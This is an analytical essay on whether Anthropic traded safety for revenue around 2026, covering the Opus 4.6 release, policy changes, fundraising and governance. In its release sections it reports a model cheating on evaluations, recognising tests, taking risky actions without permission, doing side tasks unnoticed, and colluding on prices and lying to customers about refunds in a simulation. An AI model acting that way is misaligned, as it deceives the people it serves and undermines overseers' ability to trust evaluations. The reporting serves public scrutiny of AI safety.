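TIME summarized Amodei's belief that laboratories have to build and experiment on the most powerful models to make them safe. His favourite example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*, he and his future co-founders developed it at OpenAI as a way to control AI, but it did not work on small models like GPT-1, so they needed GPT-2 and GPT-3 to test and refine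 it. Sharma's last study also supports the argument to some extent, since only a company with a popular chatbot has 1.5 million recent conversations to analyse.

TIME responded that the argument "may be true, but it's also good for business", which is a reason for suspicion but not a rebuttal. The OpenAI example raises a more serious problem. Training on human feedback later helped turn language models into products that people would pay for, and GPT-3 helped start the race that Amodei now worries about. Safety research at the frontier can therefore speed up the development of the technology it is meant to make safe. And even if researchers need access to frontier models, it doesn't follow that their employer has to sell those models or compete for first place. A laboratory could stay slightly behind the leaders and still study very capable systems. It might learn about new dangers later,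 but it would add less to the race.

The need for capital is harder to dispute. Amodei told Patel that a laboratory with no revenue couldn't raise money or buy more computing power the following year. In the interview covered by The Decoder, he imagined a model that costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. If the company spends $1 billion in 2024 on training the next model, it loses $800 million that year, even though the first model made a profit. Investors have to cover the loss, and they do because they expect the next model to earn far more.

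On this plan the company never has enough money, because each model has to pay for a more expensive one. Any long pause for safety would threaten revenue that the company has already committed to computing power. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, acknowledged the risk in a talk at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June. She called the industry's spending on computing power a bet and said "we could absolutely be wrong". Her brother told Patel that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to get into financial trouble. But a safety problem that kept its best model off the market for a year might well be bad enough, and that is when the company would most need the money to be cautious.

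Daniela Amodei's main reply was that safety and revenue conflict less often than people expect. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and businesses do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful answers. In her view, the two aims were "100% in alignment" until recently. Fortune's *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (2025) partly supports her, reporting that the company's focus on safety had reassured corporate buyers.

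But customers mostly pay for reliability. A bank has good reason to want accurate answers from Claude, but much less reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using it to design a pathogen. Individual users may even prefer a less safe product. Sharma's team found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment. Anthropic therefore needs motives other than revenue for the kinds of safety that the market doesn't reward.

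She conceded in the same talk that the tension had grown. Models were improving so fast, she said, that the company did not always have time to understand the risks before customers wanted access. Her example was the Mythos-class model, which Anthropic had decided not to release generally because of its potential for cyberwarfare, so that people would have more time to patch vulnerable software. She said it was "uncomfortable" to tell customers this. The decision came after Sharma's resignation, so it is not evidence about what he saw. But it is a much better example of restraint than a long system card, and it counts against the view that Anthropic now uses safety only as branding.

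The last part of the defence is Dario Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good example leads others to copy it. He told the Big Technology podcast, as The Decoder reported, that publishing the Responsible Scaling Policy gave people at other companies "permission" to argue for similar rules. Several rivals did adopt comparable frameworks, but Dubach objects in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused them to, since all the companies faced similar pressure from regulators. Settling the point would require knowing what people inside those companies said when they wrote their rules.

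Anthropic then gave grounds for a stronger objection. On 24 February 2026, two weeks after Sharma's last day, Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the new version dropped the commitment to halt development if the models outpaced the company's safety procedures. Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". That may be true, but it means that Anthropic's example had not been enough to persuade its rivals to adopt the commitment that mattered most.

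The company therefore depends heavily on governments. Semafor noted that Amodei had called at Davos for regulation that would force the industry's leaders to slow down. Speaking with Patel, he proposed a more gradual approach, in which companies would first have to disclose more about their models and stricter rules would follow quickly once there was firmer evidence of a danger. His sister also said that sensible regulation would have to play a part.

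Yet Amodei gave Patel a good reason to doubt that governments will act in time. He has long argued for stopping the sale of advanced chips to China, and he believes almost everyone in Congress, in both parties, shares the principles behind that policy. The sales go ahead anyway, he said, "because there's so much money riding on it". Rules that slow American AI companies would threaten at least as much money, including Anthropic's own.

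## Was safety compromised in the release of Claude Opus 4.6?

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on Thursday 5 February 2026, as Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* records. Sharma posted his letter the following Monday, 9 February. The next day Anthropic published its sabotage report on the model and announced it on its Responsible Scaling Policy web page. The announcement changed no rules, although South First called it a "safety governance update". Anthropic lists no new version of the policy between May 2025 and 24 February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document.

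Anthropic aimed the model at paying professionals. Its *System Card* (2026) advertised strengths in software engineering, financial analysis, document creation and research. The timing of Sharma's resignation therefore made it easy to guess that he objected to how the company had prepared a commercially important product. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* encouraged that reading by setting that week's departures against employers who "speedrun product improvements and updates".

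The public documents don't show that Anthropic skipped a required safeguard to release Opus 4.6. They do show that Anthropic's evidence on one important question had become thin and that outside testers had very little time.

### Safeguards and the biology tests

Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3. In October 2024, it had published plans for four layers of protection against misuse at this level: limits on who gets access, filters that screen prompts and answers in real time, later checks for misuse, and a fast response to new jailbreaks. Sharma had worked on defences of this kind.

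These protections may have been incomplete. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. If the gap was in the level 3 filters, which Anthropic first used in May 2025, it must have spanned the Opus 4.6 launch. That would be a safety failure, but Anthropic can't have given up a protection for money if it believed the protection was working.

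Anthropic then had to decide whether the model needed more than level 3. Three internal teams tested it, and a fourth criticized their findings. Anthropic does not list Sharma's team among the four. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive made the final decision. A critic could fairly point out that the chief executive was also responsible for the company's revenue.

A model crosses one threshold if it gives substantial help to a moderately funded state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's automated biology tests were largely saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to rule out danger, so the company relied on expert testers and trials with people. In one trial, twenty molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to plan novel laboratory work. Those using Claude scored about twice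 as well as those with only the internet. But the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, and the results for Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from those for Opus 4.5.

In another trial, experts tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, which Anthropic acknowledged might have affected the results. The comparison may therefore make the new model look less helpful than it was.

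Anthropic had also changed this trial's threshold for an important warning from an average below 4.5 errors to an average below 1.8. It said that, after further analysis and advice from experts, it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. Loosening a limit just as models approach it looks bad, but the change didn't affect this result, because 6.6 errors is above both thresholds.

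Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the weapons threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked. This was probably the decision with the most money at stake, because crossing the threshold would have required level 4 safeguards, and preparing those could have delayed the launch.

### Could the model replace a researcher?

The policy also has a threshold for automated AI research, because a company whose models do its research might advance faster than it can check for danger. A model crosses this threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

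Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests that Anthropic had designed to rule this out. In one, it made a piece of low-level code 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with an experimental set. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold gain would take a human expert about 40 hours. On a set of small research projects, the model scored 0.612, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold. It did worse at writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, failing about a third of the complex tests.

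Because the tests were no longer of much use, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, thought less of the model's abilities. It also reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

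METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found several problems with this survey. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a broader risk report that relied on the same 16 people. "None of the 16" was inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below a 50% chance, so an employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could do a researcher's job would have counted as evidence that it couldn't. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, which could have biased the result, although METR saw no sign that it had pressed them hard.

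Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", said it was in a "gray zone", and expected models to cross the threshold soon.

However, a different answer would have changed little in practice. When a model crosses this threshold, it must have level 3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and Anthropic must write a case that identifies the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them. Anthropic wrote such a case anyway, in its sabotage report of 10 February, so it had no obvious commercial reason to distort the survey.

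Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Tech Brew quoted a more alarming line from it about "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse", including support for chemical weapons development. The finding came from tests where the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, and the help it gave was minor.

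### Signs of haste

Anthropic came closest to admitting that it had rushed in the system card's passage on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. A model with dangerous aims could have used that access to tamper with its own evaluation. Anthropic warned that teams on compressed development schedules "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

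Anthropic did not think test tampering had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It argued that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of any in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because tampered tests might have missed the evidence. Anthropic did not say what caused the time pressure. A launch date set to please customers or keep up with a rival would explain it. This passage is the closest match in the release documents to the "pressures" in Sharma's letter.

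Outside testers had little time too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days on an early version, and Anthropic does not explain why it had only three. The institute found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the model might behave differently when it suspected a test. Given two conversations, one of them a test, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week each for its work on biology and hacking.

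Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch. It saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but did not trust the results because the model remarked so often that it was being tested. Better experiments would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked that nobody count its work as evidence either way. Anthropic said it remained interested in further testing. It chose to launch rather than wait until Apollo had an answer, though the card does not show whether revenue was the reason.

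Anthropic also took smaller shortcuts, such as skipping three of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". This hardly mattered, since the model solved nearly all the others. The policy sets no formal threshold for hacking, and Anthropic said that all its current hacking tests had become too easy for the model. It responded with new tools to detect misuse and promised harder tests.

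Anthropic's general explanation for the saturated tests is that models are improving faster than anyone can measure them. It also argued that asking staff about their real work could eventually be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. METR disagreed in part, writing in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that it was still feasible to build tests that establish an upper limit on current models' abilities. It recommended doing so instead of relying on 16 employees.

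If METR is right, Anthropic lacked better tests because it had not built them in time. It had some warning, since Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, just above the line, and Anthropic had written in that model's system card that ruling out the thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult. It released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, when a company less concerned with speed might have waited until it had tests good enough to determine whether the new model crossed those thresholds.

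### What outside reviewers concluded

METR began its review of the sabotage report on 11 February, six days after Opus 4.6 was released. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was less sure that Anthropic's tests would have caught a model hiding bad intentions, partly because Opus 4.6 could often tell when it was being tested. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

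METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. On automated research, METR said it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original risk report. It came to agree because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic had none of that later evidence when it launched the model, so it seems to have reached the right conclusion without having shown enough evidence to justify it.

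METR was not fully independent in these reviews, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could veto publication. METR reported only one change from Anthropic's checks, a rewording of a minor point about how the model was trained. After Anthropic revised the sabotage report in response to METR's criticism, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was right to release the model at level 3, but that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He thought every other company's system was worse, so his criticism doesn't suggest that Anthropic had fallen behind its competitors on safety to make money.

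### What a compromised release would look like

If Anthropic had sacrificed safety for the launch, the documents might show a model over a threshold without the matching safeguards, a limit changed so that a failing model could pass, or a promised report that never appeared. The virus trial comes closest to this kind of evidence, but the result would have been the same under the old limit. Anthropic also published unflattering findings about the model. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking permission, and had become better at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. When the testing company Andon Labs had it run a simulated vending machine business, it colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds.

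Other kinds of compromise would leave no public trace, such as an executive overruling a worried team or fixing the launch date before the tests began. METR saw a draft of the internal critique of the sabotage report and still agreed with the report's conclusion, which makes it less likely that a warning about sabotage was suppressed. METR did not review the biology decision. Sharma's two confidential documents might describe a dispute of this kind, but their titles don't mention any model.

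### How surprising is the timing?

Sharma names no model in his letter, and no outlet that mentioned the launch cited him or a named colleague as linking it to his resignation. His last day was 9 February, so he had probably decided to leave earlier, perhaps before the launch. His exit did not prompt the sabotage report either, since Anthropic had already said in the system card at launch that the report would follow shortly.

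The remaining argument is that the launch and the letter were too close together to be a coincidence, which can be checked against Anthropic's release dates. Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists Opus launches on 22 May, 5 August and 24 November 2025 and 5 February 2026. Anthropic also launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Haiku 4.5 on 15 October. Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4, so there were seven launch dates in the twelve months before the letter. Tech Brew counted five major models in about the same period, so the total depends on what counts as major.

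If Sharma had picked his last day at random, these would be the chances of it falling near a launch:

| Launches counted | Within 4 days after | Within 7 days after | Within 7 days before or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Opus launches | 16 days a year (4%) | 28 days (8%) | 60 days (16%) |
| All seven launch dates | 28 days a year (8%) | 49 days (13%) | 105 days (29%) |

A gap of four days or less after any launch would happen by chance about one time in 13, a mild coincidence and somewhat less likely than Anthropic's busy schedule might suggest. But the four-day window was chosen after the fact. People would have been just as suspicious if Sharma had left a week after a launch, or shortly before one. The chance of a departure in that wider window is nearly one in three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is dated 17 February, the day after Sharma would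 have left if he had stayed one more week.

Someone who works on safeguards may well stay until a big launch is over and then leave, in which case the launch would explain the date without being the reason for resigning.

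## What did the fundraising and Gulf money change?

On 12 February 2026, three days after Sharma's last day, Anthropic announced that it had raised another $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, which includes the new investment (Anthropic, 2026). Its pre-money valuation was therefore $350 billion, the figure that several outlets had reported alongside the resignation. Investors in the round together received just under 8% of the company.

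GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the round with the US investment firm Coatue. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment fund, was one of the five co-leads, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion*. The Qatar Investment Authority was on a longer list of significant investors. Anthropic gave no sums for individual investors, so its announcement doesn't show how much of the $30 billion came from the Gulf.

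Anthropic also reported $14 billion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. More than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years earlier, and the company had launched more than thirty products and features in January. Investors valued the company at about 27 times its run-rate revenue, which makes sense only if they expected much more growth.

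### Why the company wanted so much capital

Even $14 billion coming in may not be enough for Anthropic to fund itself, because it has to pay for each model before the model earns anything, and Amodei expects each one to cost far more than the last. Serving customers is also expensive. Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech told Quiroz-Gutierrez that answering a prompt costs an AI company much more than a search costs Google, so extra use doesn't turn into profit as easily.

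Later figures complicate this explanation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

However, Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The cash probably helped most by reassuring data centre owners, who lease out their sites for years ahead, that Anthropic could pay even if its sales disappointed. If so, the fundraising mainly increased how much computing power Anthropic could promise to buy. Those promises now put more lasting commercial pressure on the company than any single investor is likely to.

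### The July 2025 memo

Anthropic had once been more selective about its investors. Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns* reports that the company refused Saudi funding in 2024. The American Bazaar also reports the refusal, crediting CNBC, and writes that Anthropic had avoided money from authoritarian governments in general.

In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* made the message public. Amodei acknowledged that the decision would probably enrich "dictators", called this "a real downside", and wrote, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

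Particle.news reports that Amodei estimated the Middle East had more than $100 billion to invest, and thought a company that refused such money would struggle to stay at the frontier of AI. Competitors were raising huge sums, and OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, that January. To limit the damage, Anthropic would negotiate narrow, purely financial deals that gave the investors no leverage over the technology. On the ethical objection, Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was, unfortunately, "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

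That principle is easy to reject because no large company could keep it, but critics didn't need a rule nearly so strict. A business can, at some cost, follow a rule against selling shares to authoritarian governments, and Anthropic had apparently been following something like it. Amodei's sentence explains why the company can't avoid every bad beneficiary, but it doesn't explain why the company should seek investment from these governments.

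Several writers focused on the inconsistency. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal" but allowed that the dilemma behind it might be unavoidable. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the company's long effort to present itself as the one that puts safety first. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* raised a more substantial objection, recalling Amodei's earlier view that democracies must "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to avoid being overpowered.

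Amodei's best answer to this is that profit is different from control. A Gulf fund that holds shares in Anthropic gets richer if Claude sells well, but it doesn't get the model itself, the chips or a say in how either is used. That distinction addresses most of what a democracy would worry about, but it works less well against subtler influence. A fund with tens of billions still to invest doesn't need a vote to make a company careful about offending it, because the company will be hoping for its money in the next round.

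The memo is better evidence of commercial drift than anything in Sharma's letter. Amodei wrote that he disliked the choice but made it because Anthropic needed capital. It is less clear whether the safety mission would otherwise have ruled the choice out. If the mission is to keep AI models from causing a catastrophe, a passive shareholder in Doha makes little difference. But Anthropic takes a broader view of its mission. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing, the company warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and committed itself to working with free societies to counter this. On that view, taking the Gulf money compromised the mission, though it didn't weaken a test or a safeguard.

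The Gulf money does little to explain the resignation. Sharma stayed for more than six months after the July 2025 memo and did not mention investors when he left. He may have objected to the money and stayed anyway, as people often do, but that objection would have been at least as strong a reason to leave in July 2025 as in February 2026.

### What investors could control

In an ordinary company, investors exert control mainly by electing directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic gave its investors little of this power. Before the listing, its board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Holders of common shares elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with voting preferred shares, the type companies usually sell in funding rounds, elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged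 to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five "financially disinterested" members who would choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. Investors from Abu Dhabi, Doha or New York could therefore together fill at most one seat, and could not outvote the rest of the board.

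The arrangement was weaker in practice than on paper. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so for several months his side could win any vote that split along those lines. The vacancy helped the founders rather than the investors, but it was a strange lapse for a trust meant to choose a majority of the board.

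Some of the investors' rights are also secret. They are set out in an unpublished agreement, which loops thinks probably gives the investors' director some additional powers. Earlier versions of the company's charter required either that director or 61% of the board to approve decisions on a confidential list. The agreement that governs the trust was also unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might have bound the trust to appoint directors in particular ways.

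Directors' legal duties gave investors fewer grounds for complaint than they would have had elsewhere. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the listing, that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

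Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but he offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Gadinis told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public's interest. By the same logic, an investor who complained that Anthropic had delayed a model for safety would have to show more than lost sales.

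But a duty to balance the three interests doesn't rank them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the form "allows" a board to pursue profit and mission together. The board may choose caution but doesn't have to, and if it approved a risky and lucrative launch, it could also claim to have weighed all three interests. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, which gives directors considerable discretion either way.

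### Did an investor ever change a safety decision?

Neither loops nor Ortutay names a safety decision that Anthropic made because an investor wanted it. This is only weak evidence that investors had no influence, since both were describing legal powers rather than investigating particular launches, and investors usually make requests in private. An executive who expects investors to dislike a delay may also avoid it without being asked.

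Some evidence points the other way. In October 2026, Amodei answered complaints from Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, by listing things Anthropic had done in the past year at a cost to its business. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Amodei's examples include strict filters on biology questions, the delay of the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for limits on chip exports.

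Anthropic supported limits on chip exports to China even though Nvidia, which invested in the February round, makes the kind of chips those limits restrict and had an obvious interest in opposing them. An investor with a lot to lose evidently didn't get its way, although export policy isn't the same as deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Amodei chose these examples to defend the company, so they aren't a fair sample. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, but believes that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic's decision. Calvin also lists choices the company made that investors would like, including about $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei called both ordinary business. They may well be, but investors have little reason to interfere if the company is already expanding without pressure from them.

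### What the prospectus told shareholders

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. That is nearly four times the February round, and it makes the Gulf funds much easier to do without.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's document for prospective shareholders describe risks. According to Nolan, the company says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. Sharma's warning about a world in peril was therefore close to what the company later wrote in a legal document, though his warning was about more than AI.

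The passage closest to the charge of drift is in Anthropic's IPO risk section, where the company says its success depends largely on building the best frontier models. It admits that this could conflict with safety, because capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching protections (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). However, lawyers write risk sections partly to protect a company from lawsuits, so they include whatever might go wrong. The warning shows that Anthropic foresaw a possible conflict, but not that it had already sacrificed safety for sales.

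Mowshowitz had almost the opposite complaint about the prospectus. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. He also thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, the tension between mission and profit involves more than launch dates, because Anthropic's revenue depends on a development that its own safety researchers have good reason to fear.

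The financial risks also matter for safety, because a long safety pause would cut Anthropic's revenue much faster than its costs. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements and endanger its access to computing power. Estimates of what Anthropic owes for computing depend on what is counted. Mills gives a total of $750 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

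### Did the listing strengthen the trust?

The listing protected the trust from outside investors but left it weaker against the founders.

Ordinary buyers get Class A shares, with one vote each. However many of these exist, they can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, because a company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with the other 50.1%. According to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case their share votes in the same proportions as the public's.

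Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. A Gulf fund can't outvote the founders with either kind of share. Investors also lost the one board seat they had filled on their own.

| Who chooses the directors? | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four | Three, and it nominates a fourth |
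| Investors with preferred shares | One | None |
| Other shareholders | Two | Three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |

The trust has less control over its fourth nominee than over the other three. Most descriptions, including Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), give the trust four of the seven directors, but Anthropic's prospectus states only that it "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority. Ortutay explains that the trust can nominate the seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust can therefore count on only three of the seven directors. The unpublished voting agreement may have imposed a similar limit before the listing,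 so this one may not be new.

Mowshowitz says founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. Employees have a special class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the structure as very hard to change because several parties must agree. Both accounts can be true, since the parties whose agreement matters most may work for the company.

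How much this matters depends on whether the founders can be trusted to put the mission ahead of money. Unlike the trustees, they have a lot of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have promised to give away 80% of their stakes, which weakens the financial motive but still leaves each of them about $4 billion. The founders also run the company that took the Gulf money, so protecting them from investors doesn't protect Anthropic from their own commercial judgment.

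The trust was never designed to examine individual launches. When the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined it in June 2026, Anthropic described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They exercise their power by choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz writes that the trust can stop company decisions, but it would presumably have to do so through the directors it appoints. Under the earlier charter, Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would at least have given those directors time to act.

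The other three trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One of the five places was empty. All three are accomplished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. The trustees might notice a chief executive misleading the board, but it is less clear that they would notice when a biology test had stopped being informative.

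Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Under a written agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Outsiders can't be sure the committee would use this power, but Anthropic's trust has no equivalent.

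Outside shareholders can still put pressure on Anthropic without winning a vote. They can sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to reward staff with shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status. Suppliers may have more influence. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares around the listing and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also provides computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. If Anthropic annoyed a Gulf fund, it could find another buyer for its shares, but it couldn't quickly replace a company that keeps its models running.

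The listing also brought about the downside that Amodei had admitted to in the memo. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that the company was worth around $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Later share issues will have diluted the February investors somewhat, but if the Abu Dhabi and Qatari funds kept the shares they bought at a $380 billion valuation, they have made a great deal of money.

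Gadinis expects public ownership to do some good, because a listed company must report its finances and will face more questions about everything else. The trust may also gain power over time. The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. Until then, the trustees have the most influence when the founders already agree with them.

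## Do the military contracts and the praise for Trump show compromise?

Anthropic was working with US intelligence and defence agencies well before Sharma left. The Decoder listed that work, along with praise for Donald Trump, among the compromises it blamed on commercial pressure. Both the work and the praise are documented. But in the weeks around the resignation, Anthropic was also refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and by the end of February the government was trying to cut the company off from all federal business.

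### The contracts

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. The agencies would use it inside Palantir's data platform for tasks like processing large amounts of data and finding patterns, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024). Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships spoke for the company in Palantir's press release. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a news story shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that a growing number of AI vendors wanted defence customers "for strategic and fiscal reasons", and mentioned Meta and OpenAI.

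In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that the models "refuse less" when handling classified material. An intelligence analyst can't do much with a model that refuses to read secret documents, so fewer refusals here don't necessarily mean a weakened safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model.

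In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed its own two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Even if the department had spent the full amount, $100 million a year would have been less than 1% of the run-rate revenue Anthropic reported in February 2026. In its announcement of the agreement, Anthropic also mentioned that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was opening Claude to more than 10,000 staff, for research that included nuclear deterrence.

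Some of Anthropic's supporters thought a safety company shouldn't do military work at all, since military demand could speed up the race that the company was founded to make safer. Its legal purpose, the "responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, could include or exclude helping an army, depending on what one thinks of the army.

### What the usage rules allowed

Anthropic's usage policy sets out what customers agree not to do with Claude. The company announced its first exceptions for government in June 2024, five months before the Palantir deal. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but the bans on designing or using weapons, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations still applied to them.

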